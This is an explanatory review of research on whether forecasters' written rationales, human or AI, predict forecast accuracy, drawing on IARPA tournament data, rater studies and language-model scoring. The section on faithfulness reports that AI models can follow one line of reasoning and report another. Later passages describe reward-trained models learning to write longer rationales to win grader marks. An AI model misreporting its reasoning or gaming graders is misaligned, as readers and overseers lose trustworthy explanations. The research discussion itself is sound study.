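# Do persuasive rationales for forecasts and strategic advice track accuracy?

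## What are rationales for, and in what different ways can one be good?

A rationale is the written reasoning that a forecaster or adviser gives a reader in support of a judgment. The judgment may be a probability ("a 20% chance of a strike by June") or a recommendation ("sell the shares"), and the writer may be a person or an AI model. Readers can seldom check a judgment about the future when they receive it, so they assess the rationale instead and treat its quality as a sign of the judgment's quality. Most studies of whether this works use forecasting tournaments, in which many people put probabilities on the same events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known.

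On 20 December 2013, a participant in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, gave a 2% chance that the six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January. The two-sentence rationale was that time was running out and that the United States kept insisting on discussing nuclear weapons, which Kim Jong Un had shown no willingness to do. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) reproduce this entry in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, their study of more than 55,000 rationales from the tournament. Its length is typical, as the median text in their sample has 35 words, even after they excluded those under ten words, including the stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast", which appears over 37,000 times.

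Even a two-sentence rationale is of some use beyond the 2% forecast itself. A reader who hears on Christmas Eve that Kim has offered to discuss the weapons can tell that one reason for the forecast no longer holds but the other, the short time left, still does.

AI systems write at greater length. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The answer took five minutes, cost $8, and put the chance at 7%, with four reasons and 212 sources. The reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project he was asking about had a tight timetable, people would not bother with regular nasal sprays for a mild illness, and the country lacks the surveillance to show that infections had halved. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (the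 label for top performers in forecasting tournaments) gave 5–10%. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same evidence, and nobody can check the answer until 2040.

A reader also can't assume that the forecast behind such a text is bad. In the summer 2026 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.935), according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute announced similar parity on its own benchmark in July, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

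### Who relies on them

Under *ICD 203*, the analytic standards of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, US intelligence analysts should explain the basis for both the likelihood they attach to a major judgment and their confidence in that judgment.

Investors consistently rank stock analysts' written reports above the earnings forecasts and recommendations in them, according to an annual survey cited in *The Value of Information from Sell-side Analysts* (Lv, 2024). Lv converted the text of some 223,000 reports on large US companies into numerical representations and tested how well these explained the companies' share returns over the three days around publication. The text explained 10.2% of the variation in returns, the analysts' numerical forecasts explained 9.0%, and the two together explained 12.3%. This is evidence that report text carries information the market responds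 to, but it doesn't show that the analysts were right about the companies, because the returns measure only the market's reaction at the time.

Policy staff have their own reasons for wanting rationales. The executive director of the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, is a former adviser at the British finance ministry and warns in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that a minister's private office will probably send back a raw percentage as too technical. The director thinks a better-reasoned memo matters most, and that few officials care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than the next. In the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters*, the superforecaster Michael Story says that during the pandemic Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, found explanations of what was going on more useful than forecasts, because officials could reason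 from them about their options. Wanting explanations is sensible, but a wrong one can misdirect several decisions, while a wrong percentage misdirects one.

### Four properties of a rationale

People call a rationale "good" in four senses that are easy to confuse. It can have high graded quality, meaning that a human or AI reader scores it well. It can be persuasive, meaning that it moves the reader towards its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is right. It can accompany an accurate forecast. And it can be faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the judgment.

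An invented case shows how a rationale can be good in one way and bad in another. A shipping firm wants to know whether dockworkers at a certain port will strike in June. The true chance is 80%. The firm's analyst, Mara, writes the forecast. A reviewer scores her rationale from 1 to 5, and a logistics manager, who initially puts the chance of a strike at 50%, decides whether to reroute cargo.

A forecast can be accurate even when its rationale is unfaithful, poorly rated and unpersuasive. Mara copies an 80% forecast from a prediction market. House rules forbid her to cite markets, so she looks up the union's record and writes three lines about its last two strikes. The forecast is exactly right, but the rationale is unfaithful because it is a post-hoc justification, written to support a conclusion she had already reached on other grounds. Had the market stood at 30%, she would have written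 30% and found three different lines. The reviewer thinks the lines are thin and gives them a 2. The manager thinks old strikes prove nothing and stays at 50%.

Now suppose Mara's boss wants a low number, and she writes 20% to please him. She could support it with a page of base rates (how often ports like this one have had strikes), counter-arguments and sources. If the reviewer gives the page a 5 but the manager, who has read dozens like it, doesn't change their own estimate, the page has only graded quality. Or she could write only that the union's leader has just booked a family holiday for the end of June. If the reviewer gives this gossip a 1 but the manager, who loves such details, lowers their own estimate to 25%, the gossip has only persuasiveness.

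A rationale can also be faithful without being good in any other way. Suppose the boss isn't involved, and Mara forecasts 20% because she has a hunch that the union's leader is bluffing. She gives that hunch as her rationale. The reviewer rates it 1, the manager ignores it, and the forecast is far off, but the rationale states exactly why she said 20%.

Each property also requires different evidence. The reviewer's score sheet shows graded quality, and the manager's estimates before and after reading show persuasiveness. We can't check accuracy until June. Faithfulness is harder to check because it depends on what Mara would have written if the market, or her boss, had been different, which we can't learn by rereading her page.

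### Faithfulness against plausibility

The standard statement of this last point comes from research on explaining AI models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their definition of plausibility covers both graded quality and persuasiveness. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation, and believes it describes how the model reached that prediction.

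They argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility, even if the raters think they are rating faithfulness.

Their second argument bears directly on forecasting. Imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will soon do better with these explanations than without them, because highlighted punctuation looks silly and makes them distrust the wrong answer. This works even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Well-written rationales might likewise go with accurate forecasts without being faithful. Evidence that rationales track accuracy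 would therefore not show that they give the real reasons for a forecast, and unfaithful rationales could still be a useful sign of accuracy.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject a yes-or-no standard. Any explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it won't match the process it describes, and a determined critic can always find such an input. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures this by how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to slightly altered questions. Mara's three lines would score badly on this measure, because they would lead an observer to expect her number to move with the union's record, when it moves with the market.

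Human forecasters have the same problem in milder and less deliberate forms. Karvetski and colleagues note that forecasters may leave out reasons that are tacit, hard to put into words, or that they lack the time to write down, and may add justifications after the fact.

A language model writes a chain of thought, which is its reasoning text before the answer, and then a rationale, which it gives the user in support of the answer. The two can differ. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a reasoning trace from the form in which users see it, and notes that developers increasingly reuse reasoning text as an explanation for users, which was not its original purpose.

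Commercial models add a third text, a summary of the chain of thought. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, developers who use Claude models never receive the raw chain of thought. They can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newest models it is off by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which the raw reasoning is hidden and a summary is available on request. So someone who asks such a model for a forecast may be reading the rationale in the answer or a summary of the chain of thought, but not the chain of thought itself. This matters because models can follow one line of reasoning and report another when asked, as Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*.

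### Why one outcome says so little

Accuracy looks like the easy property to measure, since events eventually happen or fail to. The usual yardstick is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

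Lower scores are better. The six-party talks did not resume, so the 2% forecast scores 0.02² = 0.0004. If they had resumed, it would have scored 0.98², or about 0.96.

Luck can give the worse forecast the better score. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. Forecaster A, who is exactly right, says 70%, and forecaster B, who knows nothing, says 50%. A scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while B scores 0.25 either way. A's expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, against B's 0.25. A is better on average, but B gets the better score 30% of the time, when the event does not happen.

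The general formula shows where the noise comes from. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the unpredictability of the event itself, 0.21 here, which no forecaster can reduce. The second term is the forecaster's own error, which is zero for A and 0.04 for B. That 0.04 is the entire difference in skill between them, while A's score varies by ten times as much depending on the outcome.

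Suppose a grader reads rationales for forecasts of separate events, each with a 70% chance. Half the forecasts come from forecasters like A and half from forecasters like B, and the grader sorts every rationale correctly. The correlation between the grades and the accuracy of single forecasts would still be only about 0.15. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation.) The maximum correlation is higher when some forecasters make much larger errors than B's. But forecast-level correlations, which compare each rationale with a single outcome, will be low even for excellent graders, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the grader was fooled.

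When accuracy is averaged over ten independent questions of this kind, B finishes ahead of A about 15% of the time, and over a hundred questions about 1% of the time. Karvetski and colleagues say such averaging is why correlations are much larger at the forecaster level, where each person's accuracy is an average over many questions.

### Rewards, and what happens to a measure under pressure

Graders' scores can also be used to train the language model that writes the rationales. Developers have the model produce many answers and give each one a score, called a reward. Training then adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. An outcome reward, such as a forecast's Brier score, depends on what happened, while a process reward depends on how good the reasoning looks to a grader.

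Rewarding a model for correct answers does not guarantee sound reasoning. One early method, STaR, has a model write out its reasoning on many problems, then trains it further on the attempts that end in the correct answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a correct answer does not establish that the steps before it validly lead there. Applied to forecasts, the same method would train the model on bad rationales whenever the forecasts were right by luck.

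Process rewards are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. A measure is useful while it tracks what people care about. Once someone optimises the measure itself, the easiest way to raise it may not change what people care about, and the link between the two weakens.

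Human raters in the tournament gave longer rationales higher marks, although length had almost nothing to do with whether a forecast was accurate. When people write without thinking about the marks, this bias only adds noise to them, but a model trained on those marks would be rewarded for writing longer rationales.

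## Do rationales that readers rate highly come with more accurate forecasts?

Most of the evidence comes from the final season (August 2014 to June 2015) of the IARPA tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Forecasters marked which of their rationales they thought were worth sharing. The organisers removed the writer's name and the probability, then showed the text to a separate group of trained forecasters, who were working on the same questions on another platform. On average, about eleven of them rated each rationale on a scale of 1 to 5 (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*).

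The scale's labels ran from "not at all useful" to "extremely useful", but they also mentioned CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist from the tournament's training course. Its steps include looking for comparable past events, searching for information, and working out who the key players are and what they want. A high rating could therefore mean that the rationale helped the reader, that the writer had followed the course, or both.

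The paper's appendix, *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, gives an example of one forecaster's rationale changing another's forecast. The question was whether a no-fly zone over any part of Syria would be officially announced before 1 March 2015. Forecaster A said 15%, reasoning that a zone would need hundreds of American aircraft and cost about $1 billion a month, that it had no UN mandate, and that Russia opposed it. Forecaster B read A's rationale and four others, rated A's a 4, and lowered her forecast from 30% to 15%, citing A's rationale as the reason. No announcement came, so B's Brier score improved from 0.09 to 0.0225.

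### Single forecasts and whole seasons

Karvetski and colleagues tested whether such ratings go with accuracy in general. They limited the data to yes-or-no questions and to rationales with at least ten words and three ratings, which left 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales on 87 questions. So that people who chose easy questions would not look more accurate, they compared each forecast's Brier score with that of the local crowd, meaning the median of the eleven most recent forecasts by different people.

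The average rating of a rationale correlated with the accuracy of its forecast at r = .07. Among the 141 forecasters who had at least ten rated rationales each, a forecaster's average rating correlated with their accuracy over the season at r = .40.

A rough conversion shows how different these numbers are in practice. Suppose a reader takes two rationales at random and backs the one with the higher rating. If ratings and accuracy both followed bell curves, a correlation of .07 would make the reader right about 52% of the time. At .40, a reader choosing between two forecasters would be right about 63% of the time. (Brier scores do not follow a bell curve, so these percentages are only a guide.)

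The ratings were of limited use for judging single forecasts, and helped mainly to identify some of the weak ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the rationales into nine equal groups by rating. Forecasts in the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.10 Brier points on average, and those in the third-lowest group by 0.05. Within the middle third of the ratings, and within the top third, higher ratings came with no detectable gain in accuracy, so readers had no reason to prefer an excellent rationale to a fairly good one.

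The correlation of .07 doesn't by itself show that the raters judged badly, because luck would hold down the correlation even for a grader who never made a mistake, as the 70% example in the previous section showed. A forecaster's track record is a useful comparison. Among forecasters active in two consecutive seasons, accuracy in one season correlated at .70 with accuracy in the next, but at only .13 with the accuracy of single forecasts. The ratings' correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts was therefore about half that of a whole season of past results, which is respectable given that the ratings require no past results.

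The raters did worse in the other comparison, which was with an automated score for the same 5,190 rationales. Karvetski and colleagues built this score from a language model's marks for sixty reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs). It correlated with forecast-level accuracy at .23. Both correlations involve the same forecasts and outcomes, so luck in the outcomes can't explain the gap. This suggests that the raters missed something, although the automated score had some advantages, discussed below.

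The .40 correlation for forecasters comes from only 141 people, so sampling error alone means the true value could be anywhere from about .25 to .53. It also depends on averaging over many rationales. When Karvetski and colleagues included all 409 people with at least one rated rationale, the correlation fell to .26. Chang and colleagues report a correlation of almost the same strength in their appendix, −.27 (negative because lower Brier scores are better). Both analyses use the same season's ratings, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

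The ratings identified better forecasters moderately well, but only after many people had read many examples of each forecaster's work. The .07 figure is the best that someone reading a single memo can expect, because it comes from ratings averaged over about eleven readers.

### What the raters rewarded

The ratings themselves were easy to predict. A statistical model using the reasoning patterns and the length of the text predicted a rationale's average rating with a correlation of .74. Two features stood out. A fact-based style correlated with ratings at .64, and the square root of the word count did so at .62. (The square root fits better than the raw count, at .48, because going from 20 words to 40 impresses readers more than going from 220 to 240.)

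The correlation between length and forecast-level accuracy, by contrast, was −.03 among the rated rationales and between −.01 and .01 across the whole tournament.

Still, the raters had some reason to prefer long rationales. Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, point out that writers had no strong incentive to write at length, so a long rationale was probably a thorough one. Across the whole tournament, forecasters who wrote more were also somewhat more accurate over a season (r = .24), perhaps because diligent people both write more and update their forecasts more often. This may account for part of the .40. Readers can therefore take length as some evidence of a careful forecaster, but they would be wrong to conclude that a forecast with a long rationale is better than the same person's forecasts with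 shorter ones.

Writers seem to have shared readers' taste in rationales. Most rationales in the rated set were there because their writers had chosen them as worth sharing, and the organisers had told at least some writers to choose only those that best showed their skill. Rationales in this set averaged 133 words, against 60 in the tournament as a whole, and contained more of the sixty patterns (13.5 against 10.7). Yet their forecasts did slightly worse relative to the crowd, trailing it by an average of 0.06 Brier points, compared with 0.04 in the whole tournament. The comparison isn't clean, because the larger sample covers four seasons and the rated set only one, but it gives no sign that the rationales people chose to share came with their best forecasts.

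Raters' preferences for individual features mostly matched how those features related to accuracy. They rated rationales higher for facts, concrete detail and attention to timing, which went with better forecasts, and lower for gut feeling and oversimplification, which went with worse ones. Across all the features, the correlation between how much raters liked a feature and how well it predicted accuracy was .45.

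Raters did not weight the features of a rationale by how well they predicted accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues ran two regressions on the same features, one predicting ratings and the other predicting accuracy. Features tend to occur together (a long rationale usually contains more facts, for example), and regression estimates the contribution of each while holding the others fixed. The two sets of weights were almost uncorrelated (r = .06). Length had the largest weight in predicting ratings but a small negative weight in predicting accuracy. Extreme confidence, meaning statements that something will or won't happen or is nearly certain, had a negative weight in predicting accuracy that was larger than any other feature's, but almost no weight in predicting ratings.

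The raters also disagreed with one another a good deal. Among 850 pairs of raters who had at least 100 rationales in common, the average kappa was .24. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even on whether a rationale deserved more than a 3, two raters agreed only 68.6% of the time. Two language models agreed 82% of the time on whether a reasoning pattern was present, but spotting a named pattern takes less judgment than deciding how useful a text is.

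It would be tempting to blame the low accuracy correlation on this disagreement. The arithmetic rules that out. Two raters' scores correlated at .33 on average. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k raters, where r is the correlation between two of them, is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 11 and r = .33, this gives .84. If another eleven trained forecasters had rated the same rationales, their averages would have correlated with the original averages at about this level. As a group, the raters had fairly consistent preferences, but these had little to do with whether the forecast was right. By the same arithmetic, a single rater's score would correlate with forecast-level accuracy at only about .04.

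### Was the automated score a fair rival?

The human raters never saw the forecast probability, but the language model's prompt included it. Only the model could therefore check whether the forecast matched the rationale. Two of the sixty patterns concern this match, and a match had the largest positive weight in the forecast-level score. The model could also recognise extreme confidence from a forecast of 2%, even if the wording was mild.

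If A had put 40% above the same rationale about Syria, B would presumably still have rated it 4, but A's Brier score would have been 0.16 instead of 0.0225. A reader who sees only the words can judge whether they argue for a higher or lower probability, and perhaps how strongly, but the Brier score depends on the number. The language model also saw the number, so it could have noticed that 40% is hard to reconcile with a long list of reasons why something won't happen.

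The automated score had another advantage, because Karvetski and colleagues fitted its weights to accuracy in the first three seasons before applying them to the fourth. They did not fit the raters' scores to accuracy, and the raters judged rationales on usefulness and the checklist, not on how likely the forecast was to be right. The raters also worked without the forecast, which the automated score took into account. These comparisons were exploratory, as Karvetski and colleagues had preregistered only a test of the automated score against older text-analysis methods.

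Deleting the probabilities from the prompt and scoring the rationales again, or showing the probabilities to new raters, would show how much of the gap between .07 and .23 remains under equal conditions. Until then, the gap shouldn't count as a measure of how much better language models read rationales than people do. The finding about length is more reliable, because raters could see how long a rationale was, and not seeing the probabilities didn't force them to reward length. They could also see most of the confident wording.

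### Did the rationales help the people who read them?

A rationale might be useful to a reader even if the forecast it supports is poor. A's list of military obstacles would have been just as informative if A had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Schwartz and colleagues tested this with ratings from the same season, so they examined a different question using largely the same texts.

They gave each rationale three measures:

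- Its rating is the average mark from readers.
- Its influence is the share of readers who changed their forecast after reading it.
- Its benefit is how those changes turned out, with each one counted only as an improvement or a deterioration.

In the Syrian case, the 4 counts towards the rating, B's move from 30% to 15% towards influence, and her improved Brier score towards benefit.

Readers changed their forecasts more often after rationales they rated highly, but those changes were no more likely to be improvements. Ratings correlated with influence at r = .45 across 8,498 rationales. Benefit could be measured only for the 4,317 rationales that had led at least one reader to change a forecast, and among these it correlated with ratings at .01 and with influence at .06. Length correlated with ratings at .59, with influence at .24 and with benefit at .02.

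The benefit measure is very noisy, however. It records only whether a change made a forecast better or worse, so a move from 30% to 29% counts as much as a move from 30% to 5%. Schwartz and colleagues also note that many scores rest on a single reader's change. Chang and colleagues report that 85% of all changes improved accuracy, which left little variation to explain. Some of those changes may have helped simply because time had passed. When a deadline is approaching and nothing has happened, lowering the forecast usually improves it, whatever the reader has just read.

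This noise could make a real effect look small. Suppose each rationale leads to one change, and that change has an 80% chance of helping for half of the rationales and a 90% chance for the other half. Even if raters sorted the two kinds perfectly, the correlation between rating and benefit would be only .14. With 4,317 rationales, the study's observed correlation of .01 is consistent with a true correlation between about −.02 and .04. So if rationales differed as much as in this example, the raters detected less than a third of the difference. If rationales hardly differ in how much they help, the raters had little to detect, and we can't infer much about their judgment from the .01 correlation.

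Schwartz and colleagues have some evidence that rationales differ in benefit. They trained a model on the words, grammar and topics of the texts, and it predicted benefit at .21. Helpful rationales used more words like "no" and "unlikely", and more conjunctions like "though" and "whereas", while highly rated ones had more news articles, quotations and numbers. But they tested this model on 500 rationales with more than three changes each, where benefit is less noisy, and they correlated the ratings with benefit across all 4,317. The ratings might also have predicted benefit better on the 500. The negative words may also reflect only that most events in such tournaments don't happen.

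Highly rated rationales probably produced more total improvement than poorly rated ones, because they prompted more changes and most changes helped. The .01 means only that a change prompted by a highly rated rationale was about as likely to help as one prompted by a poorly rated rationale.

Chang and colleagues found something similar in the only experiment here that deliberately pushed writers towards better ratings. They randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to be judged on the accuracy of their forecasts, the quality of their process, or both. Half of the process score came from readers' ratings and half from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating often and linking to sources.

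Forecasters judged on process received ratings about 0.17 points higher on the five-point scale than those judged on accuracy. According to the appendix, longer texts and more use of the training checklist explain most of this difference. Readers changed a forecast after 10.6% of viewings of rationales from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group, and the average gain in accuracy from each change was about the same.

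But the process group's own forecasts were worse. When Chang and colleagues averaged each group's forecasts, the process group had a Brier score of 0.330 and the accuracy group 0.277, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2. Among individual forecasters, the gap was small and depended on the measure of accuracy. So getting people to write better-rated rationales did not make their forecasts more accurate, even though better forecasters tend to write better-rated rationales.

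The process group also got less feedback. They learned how each question resolved, but unlike the accuracy group, they received no accuracy scores until the season ended. This may have hurt their accuracy more than any effort they spent on pleasing readers.

### Better ratings in the Team Dynamics experiment

A more recent experiment gives some evidence that readers' ratings reflect more than the taste for long texts suggested by the ACE results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 Team Dynamics study, thousands of people made forecasts alone, wrote rationales for them, and later rated each other's rationales. Karvetski and colleagues applied their automated score to these rationales without refitting the weights.

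They used only forecasts that people made before any contact with a team. Applying the same filters for length and number of ratings left 42,809 rationales. The correlations with accuracy in the two datasets were as follows.

| | ACE, single forecasts | ACE, forecasters | Team Dynamics, single forecasts | Team Dynamics, forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' ratings | .07 | .40 | .19 | .33 |
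| Automated score | .23 | .50 | .16 | .46 |
| Number of cases | 5,190 | 141 | 42,809 | 2,221 |

For single forecasts, readers did better than the automated score. By the rough conversion used earlier, .19 means that the higher-rated of two rationales would come with the more accurate forecast about 56% of the time. Accuracy rose with the ratings across their whole range, including the middle and top thirds, whereas in ACE the ratings had only helped to separate the worst forecasts from the rest.

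This happened even though readers had the same tastes as in ACE. The square root of the word count was again a strong predictor of ratings (.53), this time stronger than any of the sixty patterns, followed by a fact-based style (.43). A model trained to predict ratings in ACE still predicted them fairly well here (.54). So ratings can carry information about accuracy even when readers favor longer rationales.

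One change was that participants rated how helpful a rationale was for updating their own forecasts, with no mention of the CHAMPS KNOW training checklist. A reader who wants to improve a forecast has a reason to look for arguments that are likely to be right, but one who is also marking the writer's use of the checklist has a reason to reward any mention of comparison classes, even if the comparison is bad.

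The studies also selected rationales differently. In ACE, writers submitted their own work for rating, which probably removed many careless texts. Team Dynamics kept careless texts if they had at least ten words, and those are the easiest to rate low. This difference in selection can't be the whole explanation, since the ratings also separated forecasts near the top. The selection in ACE also didn't hurt the automated score, which did slightly better on the rated rationales than on the full set.

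ACE asked for the probability of an event, whereas Team Dynamics asked people to estimate a quantity by giving three values. They put the chance that the true figure would fall below the lowest value at 25%, below the middle one at 50%, and below the highest at 75%. Karvetski and colleagues scored these estimates by their distance from the true figure and ranked everyone within each question. Luck may have affected these scores less, because a number shows how far off each person was, while a yes-or-no outcome shows only whether the event happened. This makes .07 and .19 hard to compare directly. It doesn't explain why readers' ratings overtook the automated score, because any reduction in luck should have helped both.

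The automated score was at a new disadvantage, though. Its weights came from political yes-or-no questions a decade older, and Karvetski and colleagues had to reword five of the patterns to suit the new format. In ACE, it had been compared with the raters on the kind of questions its weights came from.

Readers in ACE could not see the forecasts, but Karvetski and colleagues don't say whether the Team Dynamics readers could. If they could, the .19 may reflect the forecasts as well as the reasons given for them. Readers could have rated a rationale as more helpful when its forecast was close to their own. Most people's estimates lie fairly near the middle of the crowd, which is usually more accurate than the extremes, so this habit would link ratings to accuracy without anyone weighing the arguments. Even if the forecasts were hidden, rationales for numerical estimates often reveal them, because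 it is hard to explain why one expects inflation of about 3% without mentioning 3%.

The lead over the automated score is also less certain than it looks. The difference between .19 and .16 is statistically significant (p < .001) across 42,809 forecasts, but those forecasts cover only 24 questions. If one of the 24 quantities had turned out unusually high, everyone who had guessed high would have scored better, and whatever style of rationale they happened to favour would have appeared more accurate. The order might reverse with another 24 questions. The ACE comparison, with 87 questions, has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

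The two datasets agree much better over many forecasts. Readers' average ratings correlated with forecasters' accuracy at .40 in ACE and .33 in Team Dynamics, a difference well within the uncertainty of the smaller ACE sample. The automated score correlated more strongly with accuracy in both datasets, though its lead in ACE could be chance (p = .097). Part of its lead arises because Karvetski and colleagues fitted one set of weights to predict the accuracy of single forecasts and another to predict forecasters' accuracy over a season, but only averaged the human ratings. Readers may also notice things that matter for one question but cancel out over twenty, such as a relevant report that only one writer had found.

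## Which features of a rationale do predict accuracy?

Researchers first looked for signs of accuracy by counting words and phrases. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared rationales from the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate of 2,284 users of the public site Good Judgment Open. The top group wrote longer rationales, used less emotional language, included more numbers and quoted sources more often. They referred more to the past and less to the present and future. They also hedged more, with typical phrases such as "it seems unlikely", while "will continue to" was typical of the bottom group.

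Software trained on these texts identified a forecaster's group correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was easier because the middle of the ranking was left out. When Zong and colleagues used the top and bottom 1,000 forecasters, nearly everyone in the ranking, the software was right about 65% of the time.

Hedging is an ambiguous clue to accuracy. Zong and colleagues also studied some 16,000 notes by 19 stock analysts, adjusting for each analyst's usual error to compare the same person's better and worse earnings forecasts. Here the more accurate forecasts came with fewer uncertain statements. The researchers suggest that skilled forecasters hedge more in general, but that anyone is more likely to be right when they feel sure. If so, a hedged rationale suggests a more skilled forecaster, but also a forecast less accurate than that person's usual ones. The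 result may instead reflect a difference between company earnings and geopolitics, and 19 analysts are too few to settle the question.

*What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) tested two ideas from psychology. The first was that good forecasters use comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that show how often an event happens. For example, a 2019 tournament question asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster reasoned that Kim goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017, which is at least the start of a comparison class. The second idea was that good forecasters show dialectical complexity, which means weighing conflicting considerations ("however")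 instead of piling up reasons on one side ("moreover").

The preprint *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* describes training software on 200 rationales, half of them with a comparison class, and then applying it to two tournaments. Among 485 people recruited online for the 2019 tournament, forecasters' accuracy correlated at .18 with their use of comparison classes and at .20 with dialectical complexity. In ACE, the earlier IARPA tournament, the correlations were .32 and .28. Longer rationales score higher on both measures, but each measure predicted accuracy better than length did. Tentative wording was a less dependable predictor, with a correlation of .17 in 2019 and only .03 in ACE.

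Forecasters' own reports predicted accuracy less well than the software did. In the final ACE season, forecasters could tick a box to say they had used a comparison class. These ticks correlated with accuracy at .15, compared with .33 for the software's analysis of the same people's rationales.

### How Explanation Quality Markers work

Software that counts words such as "however" can't easily detect when an argument is too simple, so Karvetski and colleagues wrote plain-language definitions of sixty reasoning patterns for their Explanation Quality Markers. Before scoring the full sample, they recorded whether they expected each pattern to go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither.

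They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the question, its resolution rules, the date, the forecast, the rationale and the definitions of all sixty patterns. The model marked each pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence, or 2 for clear evidence. Scoring 55,463 rationales cost about $400.

To turn these marks into one score, they used LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a form of regression. Ordinary regression gives each pattern a weight so that the weighted sum of the marks comes as close as possible to the observed accuracy. With dozens of overlapping patterns, some of those weights will reflect accidents in the data. LASSO therefore penalises large weights. It chooses the weights β that minimise

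Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

Here yᵢ is the accuracy of forecast i, xᵢⱼ is its standardised mark on pattern j, and λ sets the size of the penalty. LASSO sets a pattern's weight to exactly zero if the weight would reduce the error by less than it adds to the penalty. Karvetski and colleagues dropped 10 patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. Of the other 50, LASSO kept 19 for predicting the accuracy of single forecasts and 20 for predicting the accuracy of forecasters.

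Karvetski and colleagues divided the questions into five groups, fitted the weights on four, and scored the rationales in the fifth, repeating this until they had scored every group. No rationale's score therefore depended on how its own question turned out. Testing the weights on the same forecasts used to fit them would have exaggerated how well they predicted accuracy. For forecaster-level accuracy, the researchers divided the forecasters in the same way.

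The rationale about the six-party talks shows how the marks and weights combine. Karvetski and colleagues print it without its marks, so the marks below are based only on a plausible reading of their definitions.

| Pattern | What the model looks for | Plausible mark | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | Text that fits the number in direction and certainty | 2 | +0.023 | +0.046 |
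| Timing | Time left before the deadline, used in the forecast | 2 | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| Extreme Confidence | A claim that the event will or won't happen, or is nearly certain | 1 | −0.019 | 0 |
| Inside View | Only the current situation, with no precedents | 2 | 0 | −0.027 |
| Statistical Reasoning | Past cases or data | 0 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

The two reasons both point towards no talks, which fits a forecast of 2%. The mark for extreme confidence is debatable, because the wording is mild but the number is close to certainty. The rationale loses marks for ignoring how often stalled talks like these had resumed in the past. (The two columns of weights use different units of accuracy, so weights are comparable only within a column.)

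For single forecasts, confirmation bias, meaning citing evidence for one side without looking for evidence for the other, also has a large negative weight (−0.010). For forecasters, oversimplification has the largest negative weight (−0.036), followed by a mismatch between the rationale's text and the forecast number (−0.031).

Each weight depends on which other patterns are in the model, so the weights can't be read as a list of good and bad habits. For single forecasts, calling an outcome inevitable or impossible has a positive weight (+0.011), although it resembles extreme confidence and overlaps with it. Statistical reasoning has almost no weight, but this doesn't mean base rates are useless. LASSO often keeps one of several related patterns and drops the rest, and the inside view is close to the opposite of statistical reasoning, so its weight may already capture much of the same information.

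The data also provide little evidence about techniques that few people used. The model found causal reasoning in 77% of rationales and statistical reasoning in only 19%. Ten patterns were too rare to keep, including assessing whether a source is reliable and breaking a problem into parts to estimate separately, which forecasting guides often recommend.

### How well the score predicts accuracy

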